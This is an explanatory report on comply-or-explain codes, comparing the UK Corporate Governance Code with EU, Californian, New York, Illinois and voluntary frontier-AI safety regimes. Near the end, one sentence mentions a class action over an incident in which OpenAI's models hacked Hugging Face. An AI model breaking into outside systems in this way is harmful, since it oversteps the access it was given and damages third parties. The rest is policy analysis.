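# Comply-or-explain codes for frontier AI safety

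## How a comply-or-explain code works

A comply-or-explain code combines a set of good practices, which companies may depart from, with a binding rule that every company in a given class must report whether it follows them and explain any departures. The oldest and best-studied example is the UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers how boards of directors run companies listed in London. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets UK standards for company reporting and audit, writes the Code. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's securities regulator, makes the rule requiring companies to report against it.

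Comply or explain is of interest for AI safety because it lies between a voluntary code and a detailed law. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can avoid a voluntary code by not signing it. A detailed law binds every developer, but it fixes safety methods in a field where methods change quickly. Under comply or explain, a developer could choose its own methods but would have to explain any departure from the code. More than thirty years of British company reporting offer some evidence of how useful that requirement is.

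### Where the idea came from

Around 1990 several large British companies failed with little warning. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report*, an introduction to the archive on the subject, singles out the wallpaper group Coloroll and Asil Nadir's Polly Peck, both of which had published apparently healthy accounts before they collapsed. In May 1991 the FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury to look at financial reporting and accountability. It issued a draft a year later, received more than 200 written responses, and published its final *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* in December 1992.

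The committee proposed a short Code of Best Practice. The Stock Exchange intended to require every listed company registered in the UK to state whether it complied with the code and give reasons for any area where it did not. The Exchange would enforce this requirement like any other condition of listing, if necessary by publicly censuring the company.

The Cadbury Committee argued against legislation because a statute would impose a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to follow its letter than its spirit. Years later, the FRC added in *UK responds to European Commission's Recommendation on the quality of corporate governance* that every company in a law's scope must be able to meet its requirements, so legislators tend to set them low. A code can set a higher standard, based on what well-run companies do, because a company that the practice does not suit can lawfully depart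 from it.

The committee also warned that if companies did not back its recommendations, legislation and outside regulation would probably follow. It added that any such regulation would be better targeted if it enforced practices that had already proved workable. British boards therefore faced the threat of legislation when the first code was introduced, so it is hard to say how much of the later change was due to the code alone.

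Practice did change. In the FRC's anniversary essay collection *Comply or Explain* (2012), Sarah Hogg, then the FRC's chairman, recalled that companies in 1992 still commonly had one person as both chairman and chief executive, and that this had become highly unusual twenty years later. UK companies also had audit committees well before a European directive required them, and with more independent members than the directive could demand. Hogg is not a neutral source, because she led the body that wrote the Code, and neither example shows how much of the change came from the Code rather than from shifting investor opinion. But both are consistent with the committee's prediction that practice could move ahead of the law.

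Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance who contributed to the same volume, counted versions of the code in every European Union member state and in more than 60 other countries, with the United States the notable exception.

### The code, the duty and the freedom to depart

Under comply-or-explain, companies must report against a common code but do not have to comply with it. Different bodies are responsible for the code and the reporting duty, and much confusion about whether the UK Code is "voluntary" comes from treating the two as one.

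The current common code is the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024). It has 18 principles and 41 provisions, in five sections that run from board leadership to executive pay. Because every company reports against the same text, an investor can compare forty companies' statements on a single provision. The investor could not do this if each company reported against its own governance policy.

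The FRC can also revise the code without going to Parliament. In January 2024, after a sixteen-week consultation, it published a revision centred on Provision 29, under which boards declare whether their most important internal controls worked. The FRC gave companies until accounting periods beginning in 2026 to prepare for that provision.

The Code is not binding on its own. The FRC states in its *Corporate Governance and Stewardship mythbuster*, a short question-and-answer sheet, that the Code gives it no power to take enforcement action against directors. The FRC reads the reports of 100 companies a year and may write to a company whose explanations are poor.

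The binding duty is in the FCA's listing rules, the conditions a company accepts when it lists its shares. Rule UKLR 6.6.6R(6), in the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report*, requires the annual report to state whether the company complied with all relevant provisions throughout the year. A company that did not must identify the provisions concerned, give its reasons and, where a provision imposes a continuing requirement, state the period of non-compliance. Until July 2024 the same duty was in rule LR 9.8.6R, which older writing cites. The FCA's *Corporate Governance* (2020), a review of company disclosures, describes the duty in nearly the same words.

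This part of the rule looks stable for now. The FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) will rewrite the climate and sustainability items in UKLR 6.6.6R from January 2027, but it does not change the paragraphs on the Code. The government may still change those paragraphs. *Modernising corporate reporting* (2026), a consultation by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade that closed on 30 November, includes proposals on corporate governance.

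Two features of the duty matter for any attempt to copy it. First, a business incorporated abroad that lists in the FCA's main category for commercial companies owes the same statement as a British one. Second, a company is covered because it uses the market, whether or not it approves of the Code.

The duty also applies to each provision separately. The FCA has a parallel but looser rule for corporate governance statements, derived from European law, under which a company that decides not to refer to any provision of a code must explain that decision. Becht pointed out in 2012 that the European version is weak because a company that follows none of a code can say so in one sentence, just like a company that follows all of it. Paragraph (6) prevents this by requiring a company to name each provision it has not followed.

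Finally, companies have no duty to comply. Under paragraph (6), a company may lawfully state either that it has complied or that it has not. The same rule treats board diversity this way. For example, listed companies must report whether women hold at least 40% of their board seats. A company below that figure must say so and explain why, but falling below it is not a breach.

A company does break the rules if it leaves out the statement. In its 2020 review, the FCA judged that certain companies that claimed to have applied the Code "as far as is relevant", and gave no detail, did not appear to have met the requirement. Those companies were in a different listing segment and subject to the parallel rule.

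The other breach is false reporting, though the rules require care rather than strict accuracy. Under the FCA's *Information gathering and securities publication* rules, a company must take reasonable care that the information it notifies to an official news service, or makes available through the FCA, is not misleading, false or deceptive, and omits nothing likely to affect its meaning. The FRC has found several companies that declared full compliance when they had plainly departed from a provision.

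A company can publish most of these statements without an outside check. The listing rules require a company to have its auditors review what it reports on Provisions 6 and 24 to 29, which cover whistleblowing, audit and internal control. The auditors must also review the directors' statements on whether the company can stay in business, which contain the information set out in Provisions 30 and 31. The rules require no such review for the other 32 provisions, including those on who chairs the board.

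### Principles and provisions

The Code has two levels, and comply or explain applies to only one of them. The other level consists of principles, which are broad statements of what good governance should achieve. Principle G, for example, is that no individual or small group should dominate the board's decisions, and that leadership of the board should be clearly divided from executive leadership of the business. A company must apply every principle. Paragraph (5) of the listing rule also requires it to describe how it did so, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. This approach is known as "apply and explain", and a company does not meet it by merely stating that it applied the principles. In 2020 the FCA reported that it had struggled to tell from some annual reports how the chair had led the board, or how outside directors had challenged management.

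The provisions are specific practices, and here a company has a choice. It may follow the provision or depart from it and explain.

The terms vary between countries and can mislead. The Dutch code of 2003 and the South African code of 2009 used "apply *or* explain", a softer name for "comply or explain" that, according to Becht, was meant to let companies deviate without shame. "Apply *and* explain" is stricter because it gives companies no option to decline.

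A provision is one recognised way to meet a principle, and a company that departs from the provision is proposing another way to meet the same principle. Explaining the departure therefore does not exempt the company from the principle. For example, a board that picks a chair who is not independent departs from Provision 9, but it must still account for Principle G and for Principle F, under which the chair should show objective judgement throughout their tenure.

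That backstop may not be very strong. The FRC describes the principles as simple and high-level enough for all companies to apply, so the obligations that no company may refuse are also the hardest to fail.

The listing rule has a related gap. Paragraph (5), on principles, sets a standard of quality, because the company's account must enable shareholders to evaluate how it has applied them. Paragraph (6), on provisions, requires only "the company's reasons", so a thin reason is enough. Principle C of the 2024 Code partly closes this gap. It says that a board reporting a departure should provide a clear explanation, and because it is a principle, the stricter paragraph (5) applies to it. But most of the detail on what counts as a good explanation is in FRC guidance, which is not binding.

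### A worked example: the independence of the chair

Under Provision 9, the chair of the board should be independent when appointed, and one person should not be both chair and chief executive. Provision 10 lists circumstances likely to compromise independence. They include having worked for the company in the past five years, having close family ties to its directors or advisers, representing a large shareholder, and having sat on the board for more than nine years. Chair independence was among the most common departures in the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026).

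The guidance on how to explain such a departure is the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), published in March. It has five criteria. A good explanation should:

- set the context and background, naming the provision and describing the circumstances
- give a convincing rationale for the alternative that the company has chosen
- consider the risks of that alternative and describe what the company is doing about them
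- state whether the company intends to comply, and when
- be understandable and persuasive, in plain language and with enough detail for a reader to evaluate it.

Companies may decide how much each criterion matters in their own case. The FRC adds that it helps to consult shareholders about a departure from the code and to report that they support it.

The FRC reproduces three real explanations for departing from Provision 9 as examples of what falls short. In the first, the company said that the chair's lack of independence had been "fully explained and justified at the time of appointment", so the reader has to find another document. In the second, the board said it was keeping its chairman "to retain their skills and experience and ensure continuity of service for customers". This is a reason, but a boilerplate one that any company could give for keeping any long-serving chairman. The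 third company reported that its outside directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively", but gave no argument for that conclusion.

The guidance has no strong example for Provision 9, so the following one is invented. Suppose that a listed pump manufacturer wrote this:

> We did not comply with Provision 9. The chair we appointed in March 2026 was not independent on appointment, because she ran our industrial division until 2022. We are moving all our casting from two old foundries to one new site, which will take until late 2028. Our search firm proposed four outside candidates. Two had chaired engineering companies, but none had overseen a move of this kind. The chair may be slow to question plans she helped to draw up, so the senior independent director leads every board discussion of the foundries, and the six independent directors on our board of nine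 meet without the chair each quarter. The chair will stand down at the 2029 annual meeting, and we will begin the search for an independent successor in January 2028. Before the appointment we consulted investors who hold 58% of our shares. One asked for a shorter term, and we reduced it from five years to three.

As background, the invented company names the provision and the fact that triggers it, a job that ended less than five years before the appointment. None of the three real companies discloses in its extract why the chair was not independent. The invented company's rationale explains both why this person suits the company and why an outsider might not, as the FRC looks for. It acknowledges a specific risk and gives a specific safeguard against it, while the real companies mention no risk. It also commits to dates, so a reader of the 2028 annual report can see whether the search has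 begun.

The last criterion, persuasiveness, differs from the others because it depends on the reader. One investor can count the independent directors but cannot know whether the four outside candidates were really weaker. Another might believe the whole explanation and still think that a company should not let a former manager oversee the plans she made. The criteria establish whether readers have enough information to form a judgement, but the FRC leaves the judgement itself to investors. It says on its web page for the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) that investors should determine whether an explanation is satisfactory, engage with the company where the explanation is weak, and hold the directors to account.

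In practice, many boards would rather comply than explain. The FRC (2026) acknowledged in March that companies, investors and their advisers had come to view departures with suspicion, and that some companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve them better. Its chief executive, Richard Moriarty, complained in PQ Magazine's *FRC issues 'comply and explain' reminder* that people had misread the rule as "comply or else". Becht observed that companies move towards the recommended practice partly because having to explain a departure is embarrassing. The same embarrassment discourages the candid explanations on which the system relies.

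### Compared with a pledge and a mandatory rule

The closest alternatives to a comply-or-explain code are a voluntary pledge, in which companies promise to follow certain practices, and a mandatory rule, in which the law requires the practices themselves. The law firm BCLP's *FRC advice on improving the quality of comply or explain reporting* gives the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as an example of the mandatory approach to corporate governance.

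| | Voluntary pledge | Comply or explain | Mandatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who falls under it | Companies that choose to sign | Every company in the class | Every company in the class |
| What they owe | What they promised | A public statement of compliance, or of each departure and the reasons for it | The practice itself |
| What the law punishes | Usually nothing | Failing to report, or careless false reporting | Failing to follow the practice |
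| Who judges | The signatories and public opinion | The regulator, on whether the company reported properly; shareholders, on whether its reasons are good | The regulator or a court |

A comply-or-explain code's main advantage over a pledge is that it covers every company in the class, as a mandatory rule does, so the least willing company must answer the same questions as the most willing. However, its demands on conduct are much closer to those of a pledge than to those of a mandatory rule, because a company that reports honestly can carry on exactly as before.

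The split in the bottom row is unique to this model. The regulator checks that the report exists and is honest, and leaves its merits for someone else to judge. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether a particular chair is right for a particular company, which they are poorly placed to do. But the system then needs someone with both the incentive and the power to act on a bad explanation. Shareholders have at least the power, because they vote on the election of directors every year.

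### The three parts in an AI version

The common code would be a single set of safety practices for frontier developers, written and revised by one body. It might contain a principle that developers should keep severe risks from their models within acceptable limits and, under that principle, a provision that outside experts should test each new model before release. Many of the practices could come from developers' own safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit such risks. But a company's own framework cannot replace the code, because the company chooses what to leave out.

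The duty to report would be a law requiring all developers above some threshold of size or capability, whether or not they had signed the code, to state whether they follow each of its provisions. Lawmakers would need a substitute for the stock market listing, since a developer can serve millions of users in a country without listing its shares there. The closest equivalent is probably a condition on offering models in that country, which would reach foreign developers much as the listing rules reach foreign companies.

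A developer could lawfully depart from the code by releasing a model without outside testing, but it would have to disclose this, give its reasons and describe what it did instead. It would face a penalty only if it failed to provide this account or didn't take reasonable care to ensure it was true.

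## What present AI law asks of developers that sign no code

The European Union and California already regulate the largest frontier developers, whether or not they have signed a voluntary code, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. None of these laws creates a comply-or-explain code. The EU has a detailed common code and expects developers outside it to explain what they do instead, but they give those explanations to a regulator in confidence. California requires developers to publish their safety practices, but each developer writes its own list. Two voluntary texts from late 2026, one American and one British, place no obligations on companies that did not sign.

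To compare the regimes, suppose a large developer has signed no safety code and tests its new models only with its own staff, although a code would call for outside experts.

### The EU's duties and its optional code

The EU AI Act places its heaviest safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a developer above the threshold must:

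- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

A developer cannot avoid these duties by staying abroad. Under the amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. The EU therefore already uses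 access to its market as a substitute for the stock market listing.

The EU Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, addresses who should do the testing, which Article 55 does not. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), quotes the Code's commitment that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Signatories may skip this step for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Otherwise they should give the evaluators enough computing power, documentation and time, for which the Code recommends at least twenty business days. This is specific enough for a company to state whether it follows the measure, as it could with a provision of the UK Code.

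Signing the EU code is optional. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may opt out of whole chapters and withdraw at any time. If the text changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign again, whereas UK listed companies must report against the Corporate Governance Code as revised. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. It does not list Meta.

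Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code through a formal legal act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Act did not define that phrase, so it is hard to know what approval would have meant for non-signatories. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the paragraph granting this power with one that omits it. The Commission can still write common rules where no adequate code exists, but it has already judged the Code adequate. For now, developers will probably remain free not to sign it.

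### What a non-signatory owes the Commission

Under Article 55, developers may show that they meet their duties by relying on an approved code or, once one exists, on a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written by the European standards bodies. A developer that uses neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright for all general-purpose models, contains the same requirement.

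The Commission's guidelines on the Act describe how developers that have not signed the Code should demonstrate compliance. Kodama and Chen quote paragraph 95, under which non-signatories "are expected to explain how the measures they implement ensure compliance". The paragraph suggests a gap analysis comparing the developer's own measures with those in the Code.

The phrase "shall demonstrate" in Article 55 is binding law, while "are expected to explain" in the guidelines is only guidance. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes the guidelines as not legally binding, although they will guide enforcement. The Commission uses firmer wording in its FAQ, which says non-signatories "will have to report the measures they have implemented". A developer that never prepares a gap analysis probably breaks no rule by that alone, but one that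 submits nothing at all fails to demonstrate compliance, which Article 55 requires.

The gap analysis is the closest thing in these laws to a comply-or-explain statement. A thorough one would go through the Code measure by measure and give the developer's alternative wherever it departed from the Code. However, the guidelines offer the gap analysis only as an example. The developer that tests in-house could instead address Article 55 directly, describing its test methods and arguing that they reflect the state of the art, without mentioning that the Code calls for outside evaluators.

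The Commission also warns that non-signatories to the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. For signatories, the AI Office will mainly check whether they adhere to the Code.

### Why this is not the UK model

The EU arrangement has the same two levels as the UK Code. The duties in Article 55 are like the UK principles because they are broad and no company may refuse them. Each measure in the Code of Practice is one recognised way to meet a duty, much like a UK provision. A developer that does not sign the Code of Practice has in effect departed from all its measures at once, and must still explain how it meets the duties.

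A developer that signs no code can choose its own method of compliance, but it has to persuade the Commission that the method works. In the UK, an honest reason satisfies the rule on provisions. Under Article 55, however, a developer could give a full and honest account of its in-house testing and still break the law if the Commission found the testing inadequate.

The public also sees very little. Non-signatories send their reports through EU SEND, a secure filing system, and Article 55 places the information under the Act's confidentiality rules. Articles 53 and 55 require a developer to publish only a summary of the content used to train the model, which has little to do with severe risks. Signing the Code makes little difference. CSET pointed out that signatories need to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only in limited conditions, and only as far as necessary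 to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Confidentiality lets a developer tell the AI Office how it protects its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, without also informing potential thieves. It may also make developers franker about weaknesses, since embarrassment has discouraged British companies from being frank. But nobody outside the Commission can compare two developers' explanations or notice that one of them is boilerplate.

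Even the Commission may find comparison difficult. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code identifies the stages at which developers must disclose something but lets them define what is relevant. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success on the view that the model could have done the task. Preferring to overstate a danger rather than miss it is defensible, but it is a judgement, and OpenAI did not have to label it as one. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which such judgements arise. Every developer would have to explain its choice at each point, but the Office would not prescribe the choice. Her list would resemble a set of UK principles reported on an "apply and explain" basis.

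### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). For models put on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission can now demand documents and information from a developer, and access to a model to evaluate it. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, it can request specific mitigation measures. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any mitigation the developer offers binding.

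The Commission's general power to request compliance under Article 93 covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and representatives, but oddly not the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can therefore change how a developer handles severe risks only by evaluating the model and finding serious concern, by restricting the model, or by imposing a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's provisions, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. In setting the amount, the Commission must take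 into account any commitments the developer made in a code of practice, so a signatory may get a lower fine than a non-signatory for the same breach.

These powers go well beyond any that back the UK Code. The Commission can take a model off the market, while neither the FCA nor the FRC can make a listed company appoint a different chair. Non-signatories' explanations might be better than British ones because the Commission has this power over the developers who write them. It also means the Commission has to judge safety methods on their merits, a job that comply or explain was designed to spare officials.

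### California: a public framework for each developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. Whether or not they have signed a code, it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

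The statute, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. This legally binding safety framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explainer adds that the framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and that developers may redact trade secrets and material sensitive for cybersecurity or national security.

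SB 53 comes closest to a common code in its provision on outside standards. According to the official summary reproduced by CalMatters, the bill requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Commentators have paraphrased this in stronger terms. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as documenting a developer's "alignment" with standards, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as disclosing how the company "incorporates" them.

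The clause names no standard, so it does not require developers to report against a common code. One developer might draw on a US government standard and another on an international one, and both could satisfy the law while sharing no point of comparison. Paragraph (6) of the UK listing rule would require a developer to list the parts of a standard it left out, but this clause does not. A developer could describe the three recommendations it adopted without mentioning the thirty it did not. It is less clear whether a developer could lawfully write that it had considered the available standards and incorporated none.

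California law holds a developer to the framework it publishes, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to publish a compliant framework, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report an incident. For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, $1 million is a small fraction of the European ceiling, though penalties for several violations could add up.

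This is stricter than comply or explain in one respect, because a developer that departs from its framework has broken the law, however good its reasons. Developers may therefore make fewer or vaguer promises, since the state can enforce every specific one. A common code would limit this, because a developer could not shorten the code's list of questions.

SB 53's duty to explain applies when a developer materially modifies its framework. The developer must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Readers can then compare the developer with its own past practice, but not with its competitors.

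In California, SB 53 would require the developer that tests only in-house to cover its use of third parties in its framework and, when it releases a new model, to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It could report that none were, which would tell the public something the EU regime might keep confidential. But SB 53 sets no expectation that outsiders should test the model, so the developer would not have to explain why none did or describe an equivalent safeguard.

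Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

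The absence of a common code was a deliberate choice. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. They argue that AI changes so fast that rules made too early could entrench ineffective policies, and that disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better ones. They also say California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be. A firm answer would bring SB 53 somewhat closer to a common reporting format.

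Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) takes the opposite view of the same choice. The advocacy group wants agencies to have the authority to develop formal standards, starting from the best practices in companies' own commitments, and to enforce them. It also argues that the law has no good way to stay current, because an agency reports on it each year but the text does not adjust. The FRC, by comparison, can revise the UK Code after a consultation.

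### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's SB 53 in most respects. According to Kodama and Chen, it differs mainly in giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally gives 15 days, and in requiring more detail in their frameworks. The law covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

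Older descriptions of the RAISE Act can mislead. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the version the legislature passed required developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, which would have been a mandatory rule on conduct. Two months later, Kodama and Chen called the Act "otherwise quite similar" to California's law, which contains no such general ban.

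Greater detail will make New York's frameworks more useful to readers, but it won't necessarily make them comparable, because two developers can both write in detail and still answer different questions.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. This goes further than the UK, where auditors review companies' reporting on only some of the Code's provisions. Without a common code, though, auditors will probably have to measure each developer mainly against its own framework. Such an audit can catch broken promises, but it is much less useful if the developer promised little.

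### Two voluntary texts from late 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of these state laws. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far the models behave as intended) and to have an independent board committee review internal reports on the controls. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

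The accord has since gained deadlines. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports that signatories are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. He calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

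If the in-house tester had signed, it would have to change its practice, at least as a matter of honour. Because it did not sign, it owes nothing, and no one has asked it to explain why. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU Code, are not among the six. Meta is, although it did not sign the EU Code, so a company's position on one voluntary text does not reliably predict its position on another. Reporting under the accord is also mostly internal, from managers to a board committee. Neither account of the accord mentions a duty to publish a statement of compliance.

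The British text, the Dumfries House Principles, is broader. It grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted it. The ten principles include commitments to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep it under human control, as well as commitments on fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories in December 2026, and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

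The Dumfries House text contains what the UK Corporate Governance Code calls principles, but no provisions. A signatory could claim to honour the principles whether or not it tested its models with outside experts. UK listed companies must describe how they applied each principle, but LaCasse reports no such duty on signatories. Companies that did not sign have no obligations under the text.

### The regimes compared

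The table sets each regime against the three parts of comply or explain.

| Regime | Common code | Duty on every developer in the class to report | Freedom to depart, with a published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | In part: non-signatories must demonstrate compliance to the Commission, but need not compare their measures with the Code | In part: developers may use other methods if the Commission finds them adequate, and the explanation is confidential |
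| California SB 53 | No: each large developer writes its own framework | In part: the duty covers every large developer and is public, but each reports on its own framework | No: there is no common code to depart from, and developers must follow their own frameworks. They must publish reasons for material changes |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | In part: as in California, with more detailed frameworks | No: broadly as in California |
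| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | No | In part: broadly as in California, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No: broadly as in California |
| White House Joint Commitment | In part: four points, for signatories only | No | No: non-signatories owe no explanation |
| Dumfries House Principles | In part: ten broad principles, for signatories only | No | No: non-signatories owe no explanation |

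## Three positions: pledge, report or comply

Most people who write about safety codes for frontier AI favour one of three arrangements. Some would keep the codes voluntary. Others would legally require every large developer to report on its safety practices, but let the developer choose those practices. A third group would make the practices themselves a legal requirement.

The choice matters most for a developer like the one in the last section, which has signed no code and tests new models only with its own staff. If codes stay voluntary, it owes nobody an explanation. A reporting duty would make it disclose and defend its in-house testing. A binding standard could keep its models off the market until outsiders had tested them.

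These positions partly overlap. Some signatories of the White House commitment call it only a beginning, and the state laws that rely mainly on reporting also contain hard rules, such as deadlines for reporting incidents.

### Voluntary codes are enough

The Trump administration has made the voluntary approach federal policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on an executive order signed in June, says that American companies lead the world in AI and that government "should partner with innovators – not stifle them". The order lets federal agencies vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. It states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of models. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal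 (2026), Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

The argument begins with who understands the technology. After the companies signed the White House commitment in September, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine models this complex, as Duball reported. Methods for making models safe also change quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had helped make the House AI task force's legislative proposals obsolete. If Congress had enacted them, developers might now be working under an outdated law.

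A comply-or-explain code seems to avoid this problem only in part. It lets a developer depart from an outdated provision, but it still treats one method as normal and requires anyone who uses another to justify it. Suppose the code recommends a particular test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and one developer invents a better test. That developer has to justify its test in every report, while a rival that runs the old test only has to write that it complies. Some developers would probably keep the old test to avoid having to justify a new one.

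Explanations also take effort and can reveal secrets. A UK listed company reports on 41 provisions once a year, but a developer that releases several models a year might have to do so for each one, using staff who could otherwise work on safety. Better explanations also reveal more. One that met the FRC's criteria would help a thief if it covered the protection of model weights, and might help a competitor if it covered testing. The law could allow redactions, as California's does, but a heavily redacted explanation would be unlikely to persuade anyone. The developer would still do much of the work of reporting, with little benefit to the public.

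Supporters of voluntary codes can also argue that a duty to explain becomes, in practice, a duty to comply. Sir Win Bischoff, then chairman of the FRC, said in a 2015 speech reported by Board Agenda that 94% of companies had followed all, or all but one or two, of the UK Code's provisions in 2014. A sceptic can take this as a sign that companies hardly use their freedom to depart from the code. The FRC's current chief executive has complained that people treat the rule as "comply or else".

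AI developers may have more reason than British boards to comply rather than explain, because anyone suing them could quote a published admission such as "We did not follow the provision on containment" in court. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Some American critics also argue that a duty to explain would be compelled speech, which the US Constitution restricts.

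Even the June order shows how a voluntary scheme can become mandatory in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications, citing classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government-managed review period before release. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group, which favours regulation, concluded that the United States needs clear federal standards. But if officials can exert this much pressure under a voluntary scheme, they could exert more over companies that have a legal duty to explain themselves.

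Voluntary commitments also have the advantage of speed. The six companies signed the White House commitment on 29 September, and by 3 December they had agreed to deadlines. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) reports that each company is also due to announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by the end of the year. Congress had still not passed any major AI law when Trump signed the June order, according to News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026).

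In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londoño (2026) describes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He calls it "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had fewer reservations and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

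Developers also have commercial reasons to keep such promises. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and a company whose model harms its customers can expect to lose some of them. Prosecutors can use the criminal law against people who deliberately misuse a model. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers or steal data.

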